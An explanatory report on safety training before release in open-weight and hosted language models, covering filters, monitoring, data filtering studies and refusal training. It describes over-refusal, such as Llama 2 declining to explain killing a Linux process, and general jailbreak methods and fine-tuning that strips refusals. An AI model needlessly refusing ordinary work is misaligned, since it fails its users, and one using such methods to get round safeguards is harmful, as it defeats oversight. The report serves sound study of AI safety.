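# Safety Training Before Release in Open-Weight and Proprietary AI Models

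## What a model release contains and where its safeguards sit

A large language model is a computer program that uses patterns learned from very large collections of writing to generate text and, increasingly, to write code and operate computers. Before releasing one, developers usually try to keep it from helping with serious harm by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, testing the result, and adding filters and monitoring around it. How much of this work reaches the user depends on how the model is released. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others, including the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish many of their models as files that anyone can download, run and alter.

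### How a model comes to be

Those files consist mostly of weights. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. The science journalist Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens the weights to dials that an algorithm turns during training until the system can predict humanlike text. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, a broader term that includes weights. Programmers don't set these numbers by hand, and researchers still have only a limited understanding of how they produce a given answer.

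Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. If a base model receives a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a page of exam exercises.

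Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on demonstrations of good answers and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. Safety post-training uses the same techniques to teach the model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave safely. Further training of an existing model, called fine-tuning, takes much less computing power than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

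Pretraining and safety training adjust the same weights. Those weights store both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its learned refusal to discuss nerve agents, so a developer cannot lock the refusals separately before releasing the model.

A finished model is only part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content.

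### Hosted, open-weight and open-source

Developers share their models to very different degrees. Google never let outsiders use Flamingo. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic gives wider access to Claude by letting other companies' software send requests to it through a programming interface. All three models are proprietary, and their developers keep the weights. The two that outsiders can use, Midjourney's image generator and Claude, are also hosted.

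Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate case. OpenAI has let customers adapt GPT-5 through its API. The customer supplies examples and gets a model that behaves differently and may refuse different requests, but never holds the weights. OpenAI can therefore still inspect the examples, run its usual filters around the adapted model and withdraw it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. People often call such models "open source", which overstates what the developer has released. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to release three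 things:

- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

The definition does not always require developers to release their training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical AI as the reason, because a hospital can lawfully train a model on patient records that it is not allowed to share. To meet the definition, it must instead describe the data in enough detail for another hospital to assemble an equivalent dataset from its own patients.

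Few well-known models meet this definition. When volunteers tested it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. Newer releases also fall short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data information that the definition requires.

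Someone who has only a model's weights cannot check what the developer filtered out of the training data or left in, but can still repurpose the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore treat access to weights as the main concern for governance. They also doubt that licences can prevent misuse. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. The open-source label does not imply any safety work either, because the Open Source Initiative deliberately left safety conditions out of its definition.

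### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Services differ in their defences, but a well-protected one has several. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous topics, checks the message and may block it before it reaches the main model. If the message gets through, the main model will probably refuse because of its safety post-training.

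The user may then try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around that training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as putting the request into Morse code, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, or breaking the task into harmless-looking parts. If the jailbreak works and the model starts to answer, an output filter can still block the text before the user sees it.

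Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter misses by checking one message at a time. In one of the report's examples, a user who wants to steal a car asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. Either question could come from a mechanic, and neither is very suspicious without the other. A developer that finds such a pattern can close the account and adjust the filters for every other user.

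Sophisticated attackers can often get past these layers. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that they succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. Layering helps because an attacker has to beat all the defences while the company can watch.

When the same person runs a downloaded open-weight model on a private machine, the request goes straight to the model. If the developer did safety post-training, an unmodified copy will probably refuse the plain version of the question, as the hosted model did. But the user can then try one jailbreak after another, with no filter on the answers, no log that the developer can read and no account to lose. The user can also fine-tune the model to remove the refusals. After that, the main protection left inside the model is missing knowledge. If the developer kept the relevant chemistry out of the training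 data, the model can provide little help until someone trains it on that material.

| Protection | Where it sits | Developer's hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge missing from the model | In the weights | Present | Present, unless someone trains the knowledge in |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present, open to jailbreaks | Present at first; the holder can remove them |
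| Input and output filters | Around the model | Run by the developer | Only if the person running the copy adds them |
| Monitoring of use | Around the model | Possible across all users | None by the developer |
| Account bans | Around the model | Possible | No account exists |

Model-level safeguards are protections in the weights, while system-level safeguards are placed around the model. Only model-level safeguards necessarily come with a download. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that users can trivially disable such added safeguards. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, still sees value in them because they guard against accidents and unskilled misuse and give companies that build products on the model a starting point.

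Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a cloud company that runs a copy and charges for access. That company can filter, monitor and ban much as the original developer would, but it decides whether to do so. Several companies often offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's rules can look for another.

### What cannot be undone

Publishing weights differs from every other kind of release because nobody can recall the copies and anyone who has one can change it.

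A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can withdraw the model the same day. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishing weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model proprietary can still open it later. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is itself a leading Chinese publisher of open weights. A dangerous release can still be partly contained. Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, can take a model down, which stops many casual users, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads slows the spread. The developer can also publish a safer successor. These measures don't affect copies already on private disks or other sites, and the successor protects only those who choose to install it.

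Trained refusals offer weaker protection in an open-weight model than in a hosted one because users can change their own copy of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute examined fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering and judged that an attacker could undo the current ones in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Tse and colleagues observe that a person who has removed a model's safeguards can share the altered version, so later users need no skill in fine-tuning. They add that running and fine-tuning one of the strongest models, such as Kimi K3, takes expertise and a great deal of hardware, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors; smaller models do not present this obstacle.

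The same two properties attract legitimate users. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient data to anyone, a researcher can study its internals, and a speaker of a language that large companies neglect can adapt it to that language. If a business builds on a downloaded copy, the supplier cannot switch the model off.

### Who makes open-weight models, and who uses them

No one can count the users of an open-weight model, because its files can run anywhere. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about Chinese models, but it applies to all open-weight models. The available usage figures come from intermediaries that serve different kinds of customers. Most of these intermediaries count tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

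| Source of the figure | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models | 31% in early December 2025, 78% in late November 2026 |
| Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service | 56% in August 2026 |
| Databricks, a data platform for large companies | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November 2026 |

The Vercel figure comes from Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the Databricks figures from Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers the company's own marketplace, reports that proprietary models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending there and that 79% of the tokens in November came from automated agents. These agents reread their own earlier work at every step, which greatly increases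 their token counts. A high share of tokens therefore suggests cheap bulk work more than large numbers of people.

The figures also leave out conversations in the proprietary companies' own apps, which makes open-weight models look more dominant than they are, and copies running on private machines, which makes them look less dominant. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Open-weight models now seem to be a normal part of commercial software without having displaced proprietary ones.

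Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A shortage of chips partly explains why these companies publish weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that export controls limit Chinese laboratories' computing power, and that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the models from their own data centres. In the United States, Meta popularised publishing weights with Llama in 2023. OpenAI and Google now publish some models but offer their best ones only as hosted services. France's Mistral also publishes weights.

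Many of the models in circulation are modified versions of the ones their makers released. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models and that more than 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba's safety tests of Qwen do not show how those modified versions behave.

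## Deciding whether to train for safety before release

Between July 2023 and March 2024, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI each published the weights of a language model but made different choices about safety training. Meta trained its chat models at length to refuse harmful requests. Mistral released a chat model without any moderation, and xAI released only a base model. Most of the arguments for and against safety training before release come from the explanations given by these companies and by developers who have faced the choice since.

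### Three early releases

Meta published Llama 2 as both base models and chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes giving the chat models safety post-training and having more than 350 people try to provoke harmful output. It justifies this work by observing that "not everyone who uses AI models has good intentions". It defends publishing the weights by arguing that outside researchers could find and fix faults, and that small businesses could build on a model they could not afford to train. The base models had no safety training, and Meta warned users to add it before deploying them.

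Mistral AI, a French start-up only a few months old, took a different course in September 2023, when it first posted its model, Mistral 7B, on X as a bare download link. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, the safety researcher Paul Röttger then compiled 178 questions and answers, and the site's reporters also tested the model. The model gave instructions for murder and discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Röttger's main objection was that Mistral had neither published safety tests nor told users that the model was unmoderated. Mistral added a note to its release page, *Mistral 7B* (2023), only after Röttger's post, acknowledging that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism".

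A week later, Mistral's cofounder Arthur Mensch said, "It was not a mistake," as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and argued that whoever builds an application should make it safe, while Mistral's duty was to supply the tools. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) offered one such tool, a short system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of every conversation) telling the model to avoid harmful content. With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests they tried, but anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the prompt out.

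xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave no reason at all for its choice. In xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1*, the company described the download as the raw checkpoint from the end of pretraining, with no fine-tuning for dialogue or any other use. Any account of its motives is therefore a guess. The release was also less useful to a casual misuser than Mistral's. A raw base model makes a poor chatbot, and one with 314 billion parameters will not run on an ordinary computer.

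### Why developers do it

Most people probably use a model as they find it. Someone who opens a shop's customer-service chatbot has no access to the weights, and the shop may never have retrained them. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI states that it designed these two open-weight models to follow its safety policies by default, but concedes that determined attackers could train the refusals away. The claim that unmodified use is more common than modified use is an inference. Hugging Face hosts many altered versions of models, but their number doesn't show how many people use them.

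Developers openly cite deterring misuse as a reason for safety training. In its current risk framework, xAI (2026) calls training and instructing its public models to decline clearly criminal requests its "most basic safeguard against malicious use". Meta measured how much effort such training adds for people seeking forbidden answers. Over several rounds of attack and retraining, the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a forbidden answer from the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 1.8 to 0.45, which raised the average time per success from about half an hour to more than two hours. Many people acting on impulse would give up before then. But the testers attacked the model only by writing prompts, and an attacker who can fine-tune it doesn't need to rely on prompts.

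Businesses want a model that behaves predictably in front of their customers. Mensch gave this reason in May 2026, in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), calling guardrails that stop a model from taking unreasonable actions "of fundamental importance to our clients". In the same interview, he said that choices about how defence customers use Mistral's technology "are not our business". The two statements are compatible if the customer decides what counts as unreasonable. The commercial motive therefore covers only part of the purpose of safety training. A bank has strong reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or inventing financial advice, but less reason to care whether the underlying model can explain nerve agents.

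A developer that runs its own chatbot may also have finished safety training before it decides to publish a model. xAI now tends to publish a model once a newer one has replaced it (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026). For Grok 2, which xAI published in August 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists weights for the finished model but none for the base model. The download therefore included whatever training xAI had given Grok 2 for its own users. That xAI did this for convenience is an inference, since it has not given that reason. A company with a chatbot can also publish a model without such training, as xAI did with Grok-1 when it already offered a Grok chatbot.

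Law, liability and reputation are also mostly inferred motives. xAI takes its main risk categories from the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, which suggests that legal pressure shaped its framework. Mistral's late addition to its release page suggests concern for its reputation. Mensch's view is that application makers are responsible for safety. If courts agreed, legal risk would also shift away from Mistral, though Mensch did not make that argument. Mistral does accept a duty of its own on child sexual abuse material, stating in its commitments that safety by design must cover both how it trains its models and how it hosts them.

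Publishers of open weights also have a shared interest in safety training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a single major misuse could turn public opinion against open models in general. If they are right, a developer that is careful about safety could still lose public support because of a competitor that isn't.

### Why some do less

Some researchers need a model that will handle toxic material. Meta left most toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data partly so that the model would be better at recognising hate speech, and partly because it feared that heavy filtering would accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), a study of generating replies to online hate, tested Mistral's chat model among others and noted that without guardrails it should seldom refuse.

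Needs like these justify publishing a base model beside the safety-trained one, as Meta did, but not releasing the chat model without safety training. Publishing the base model also has a drawback, because it gives everyone a version with no refusals to remove, which users only have to teach to follow instructions.

Nous Research, an American developer of open models, made Hermes 3 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens of instructions and answers, after deleting refusals from the data. It wanted a model that follows its instructions exactly and neutrally, whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) argues that a language model can do very little by itself. People give it the power to act when they build systems around it, so the report places the guardrails in those systems. It says that for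 Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", and objects that training a model to refuse closes off lines of thought before anyone has acted on them.

Other developers share part of this view. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) promised that developers could set their own guardrails and editorial tone instead of depending on the biases of a distant supplier. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it. The company still tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

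The argument from users' values is strongest where reasonable people disagree, as they do about politics, fiction or sexual content. A company in California or Paris has no special authority over how a novelist in Lagos writes a murder scene. The argument is much weaker for chemical weapons, because hardly anyone's legitimate values require a working recipe. Moving the guardrails into the surrounding system works only if whoever runs that system wants them there, and with a downloaded model, that may be the person asking for the recipe.

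Over-refusal is one complaint about safety training, and Meta admitted that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far". Jiang and colleagues asked Mistral's chat model and Meta's Llama 2 how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process. With each company's safety prompt switched on, Mistral's model explained the command, while Llama 2 declined, saying it would be unethical to harm a process. Both models answered correctly with the prompts switched off, so Meta's prompt was at least part of the cause.

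Meta's researchers estimated that Llama 2 wrongly refused about one ordinary request in two thousand. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless questions that they had chosen for their alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The rate also rose as they added safety training data. These results are a stronger reason to train more carefully than to skip safety training, especially since Mistral's alternative also had a drawback. Its safety prompt lowered the chat model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.58.

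Developers may skip safety training to save money and time, though they do not give these reasons. Meta needed hundreds of testers to attack its model repeatedly over several months. Mistral took three months to recruit its team, build its software and data pipeline, and train its first model. It called the chat version a "quick demonstration" but never cited a lack of time, and Mensch presented the missing moderation as deliberate.

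The work required also depends on how reliable the refusals need to be. A developer can get some refusals with almost no effort, but making them consistent takes more work. Meta's researchers stopped collecting written examples of safe answers after a few thousand, because the model had quickly learned the pattern, and moved on to having raters compare answers. xAI reports that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without any training data about safety. Mistral's first model also refused some requests without such training, but erratically. 404 Media found that it refused to explain how to beat one's wife but gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street. Ordinary chat data probably contains some refusals already, which would explain why Nous Research had to filter them out.

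### If anyone can remove the refusals

Another argument for doing less is that training a model to refuse is wasted effort when anyone can undo it. The factual premise is sound. Özcan and her coauthors count thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which are copies that people have deliberately modified to remove refusals. Hundreds of them were made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. A model's size doesn't protect it from a well-equipped group either. Nous Research fine-tuned the largest Hermes 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, in about sixteen hours on 128 chips (2,086 chip-hours).

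Thinking Machines and OpenAI are the developers who say most plainly that safety training can be removed from open-weight models, but both released models that refuse. Thinking Machines writes that refusals cannot be "a durable safeguard" once the weights are open. Mistral and Nous Research did less safety training, and they justify this by appealing to responsibility and user choice. The argument that safety training isn't worth doing because it can be removed is therefore better read as an observer's explanation of why a developer might skip it than as a reason any of these companies has given.

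Most users who might get a harmful answer from an unguarded model would not go looking for such a model, so the argument does not show that refusals are useless. A distressed teenager using a companion app gets whichever version the app's maker installed, and so does an office worker who pastes in a careless request. Neither is trying to defeat the refusals, which work for them as they would in a hosted model. Strangers who remove refusals from their own copies also cannot change the copy on the developer's servers, so the developer's own service is unaffected.

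The argument is stronger when applied to casual misusers, who can download a copy that someone else has altered. Meta's testers needed two hours of prompting, but a casual misuser can need only the time it takes to find such a copy. Some people will not know that altered copies exist, or will lack a computer that can run them, but Meta's figures cannot show how many. It is more certain that refusals protect ordinary users than that they deter misuse.

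Refusals do very little to stop a determined misuser who has the weights, so a developer should not count on them when judging the worst that could follow from a release. For this reason, Thinking Machines also tested versions of its own models that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot's stated motive was security, though an observer might suspect a legal one because China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier.

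### What the same developers do now

Mistral has kept its principle and built more of the tools that Mensch promised. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced a filter that sorts text into nine categories, which the company also uses in its own chatbot. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* documentation now directs customers from the old safety prompt to filters that they can adjust with each request. These filters are part of its hosted service. For people who run their own copies of its models, the company released a small open-weight filter in August 2026. The user writes a policy as a plain question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a child, and the filter returns a score. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) defends this design by arguing that no single set of harm categories is correct, since the same text may suit a security researcher but endanger someone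 on a mental-health platform.

xAI has changed more. Its framework of June 2026 lists safety training, system prompts, and filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the training would travel with published weights. Musk confirmed in February 2026 that the company would open Grok 3 as well.

Nous Research has not changed its position. Its *Hermes 4 14B* describes RefusalBench, a test the company built for Hermes 4 that rewards models for helping with requests other models commonly refuse. The company advertised the Hermes 4 models as "unencumbered by censorship", according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B* describes a later version, built on a base model from the Chinese company ByteDance, as "aligned to you".

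## Building safeguards into the model

A developer can build protection into a model's weights by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what the model learns. The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its behavior.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Data filtering starts with a choice of topics. Hardly any text is dangerous on its own. A paper on how bird flu spreads between mammals is useful to vaccine researchers and, conceivably, to someone planning an attack. By 2025 several AI companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none had published exactly what they removed, how they found it or how well the filter worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gave a full account of one attempt. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute,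 tried to prevent a model from learning about biological weapons. As a stand-in for that topic, they used 24,453 documents on related but fairly harmless subjects, such as laboratory techniques for altering viruses.

The developer then has to find such text among hundreds of millions of training documents. The team used a language model to extract specialist terms from the 24,453 documents, then ran a text search that flagged any training document containing at least two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents were not flagged and needed no further check. A word like "pathogen" also appears in food-hygiene leaflets, so the team trained a small classifier on some 198,000 labelled examples to judge the flagged documents by their content. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

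The team compared a strict filter for removing documents with a milder one. The strict filter removed everything the text search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in its final phase, when developers add more specialist and high-quality text. The milder filter was just as strict in the main part, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier rated acceptable, and the share removed fell to 4.96%. The classifier rated nearly half of the flagged documents in that phase acceptable, so the strict filter had removed a lot of harmless scientific text.

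The model's remaining knowledge was hard to measure. The usual test, WMDP-Bio, has four possible answers per question, so random guessing scores 25%, but the team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. It therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored below an unfiltered model of the same design, but circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, lowered the score further.

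The last step is to check whether the filter has weakened the model's ordinary skills. O'Brien and colleagues tested general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, and found no apparent loss outside biology. They warned that deleting so much text might still change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

Filtering training data is most likely to damage a model's abilities in neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this damage in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to remove a model's medical ability while keeping its ability in biology. One of their sample texts is about growing vegetables in water and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford instead marked individual tokens as medical and excluded only those from training, in one version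 also replacing them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, this harmed the model's ability in biology less than deleting whole documents did.

Token removal also erased medical knowledge more thoroughly than deleting whole documents did. After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. For document deletion, the figure was about 30 times. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because models this small show too little dangerous ability to measure.

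### When someone puts the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing material, using the documents that had supplied their list of terms. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two chips. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking lost its effect even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company adapting such a model for a harmless purpose could remove the protection by accident. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not restore the missing knowledge.

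The researchers did not regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run many more at little extra cost. They expected the main obstacle to be getting good data, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous dataset would require rarer expertise. How much data an attacker would need, and of what quality, is not well understood.

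Supplying the information in the prompt was much easier. The team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each that was easy for a non-expert to answer with the abstract and very hard without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. They could still use facts they were given, so a user with the right document, or an AI agent with a search engine, can supply what filtering removed. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no version withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

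O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the help is one fact from one abstract, but less so when it consists of combining forty papers that a novice could not follow, which their questions did not test. For a hosted model, the ability to use papers it is given can also be an advantage, because a company could keep sensitive literature in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for vetted users.

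The team also had a language model rewrite the dangerous biology documents to contain errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of pretraining. This barely slowed relearning and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even incorrect biological-sounding text helped the models guess.

These models were weaker than other open models of their size, had no training as chatbots, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions about facts. Results elsewhere have been mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite another team's finding that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They can't tell why, because developers seldom reveal how much they filtered or how much effort they put into it. Specialised biological models, which work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary text,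 depend on filtering even more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it their "safeguard of choice". Evo 2's developers, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a rare comparison of a large commercial model with and without filtering. According to the launch post on the Kimi website, the model is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. The model became steadily better at breaking into software as that training grew, though nobody had set out to teach it to do so. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced the ability to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The other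 was security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then ran an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

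| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training had raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and the data cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot suggests, which seems fair for a model that still solves four tasks in five. But the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. The change in ranking matters to a company whose stated aim was to avoid extending the frontier.

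One explanation for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is the kind of knowledge involved. Thinking Machines suggests that much of biology rests on specific findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. Exploiting software draws on the same abilities as repairing it. Both require reading unfamiliar code, noticing where it mishandles an input and testing a guess. An AI agent can also see within seconds whether an attempt on software worked and try again, while a chatbot that guesses at a laboratory protocol gets no such feedback. A developer who removed everything that teaches a model to find security flaws would probably have to remove much of what teaches it to program.

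Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how much of a skill a model can learn from training data that lacks examples of it. They trained small models on chess games in which no player ever gave check, then showed them positions with a king in check. When ranking only the legal replies, these models put the human player's move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks were much worse at recognising which moves were legal, since they had never encountered the rule, but they had learned from other positions most of the judgement needed to choose among legal replies.

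The two researchers also cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share in the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The short Rust functions written by this filtered model compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then trained both models further on unfiltered text, only about 0.2% of which concerned Rust. After further training equal to 13% of the original amount, the filtered model's rate was 37% and the unfiltered model's was 41%.

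By that standard, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* was small. Marosi and Antal calculate that its roughly 300 million tokens equaled 0.055% of those models' pretraining data. The comparison is loose, because the *Deep Ignorance* attack used only relevant documents, while most of the Rust model's training data was about other things. Still, resistance to 300 million tokens doesn't show that a model would resist several billion.

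Marosi and Antal also found that as filtered and unfiltered models improve, the filtered model falls further behind but needs less data to catch up. Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern in medicine, where larger models lost more from filtering but an attacker could restore the knowledge with a smaller share of the original training. A developer could therefore mistake a wider gap on its tests for a stronger filter, even though the skill had become easier to restore.

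This effect sometimes applies to facts as well. Marosi and Antal did not train their models to predict the names of countries' capitals, and the most advanced models later learned them with 1–2% of the data needed to learn them from scratch. But the names still appeared in the training text, so this was a weaker intervention than deleting the documents that contained them.

The contrast between biology and hacking may also reflect differences in how the two studies were done. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining, whereas Moonshot filtered only the later stages and built on Kimi K3, an already pretrained model, so whatever K3 had learned about security was still available. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models, and Moonshot tested whether its model could carry out attacks, while the biology test measured only factual knowledge. The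 difference between the subjects is a plausible cause of Moonshot's modest result, but late filtering could also explain much of it. Casper and colleagues treat whether offensive hacking can be separated from cyber defence as an open question.

In chess, models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times more data to learn the skill than models that had learned it and then had it removed. Leaving material out of training from the start gives better protection than trying to erase it later.

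### Teaching a model to refuse

Filtering is poorly suited to changing how a model behaves. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Developers use safety post-training to address those tendencies.

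Building safeguards into a model begins with a written policy. A useful policy specifies what the model may and may not say within a subject. For example, it might let the model explain how nerve agents affect the body and recount the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, but not give instructions for making them. The policy also has to cover how the model should respond, because a flat refusal is a bad answer to someone who writes that they want to die.

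People, or another language model, then write example requests, with answers that follow the policy. The examples need to include harmful requests, ordinary requests, and harmless requests that look alarming. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token in these answers. This is the same method as pretraining, but it uses much less text, chosen more carefully. A few thousand examples were enough for Llama 2 to learn to answer this way. But each example shows one good answer without showing how much worse another would have been.

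Preference training adds that information. For each request the model produces two or more answers, and a human rater or another model picks the better one under the policy. A common way to use the choices is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair of answers, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

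- x is the request, y₁ the answer the rater preferred and y₂ the one the rater rejected.
- π(y₁|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, and π(y₂|x) the probability it gives to the rejected one.
- π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Each fraction therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer.
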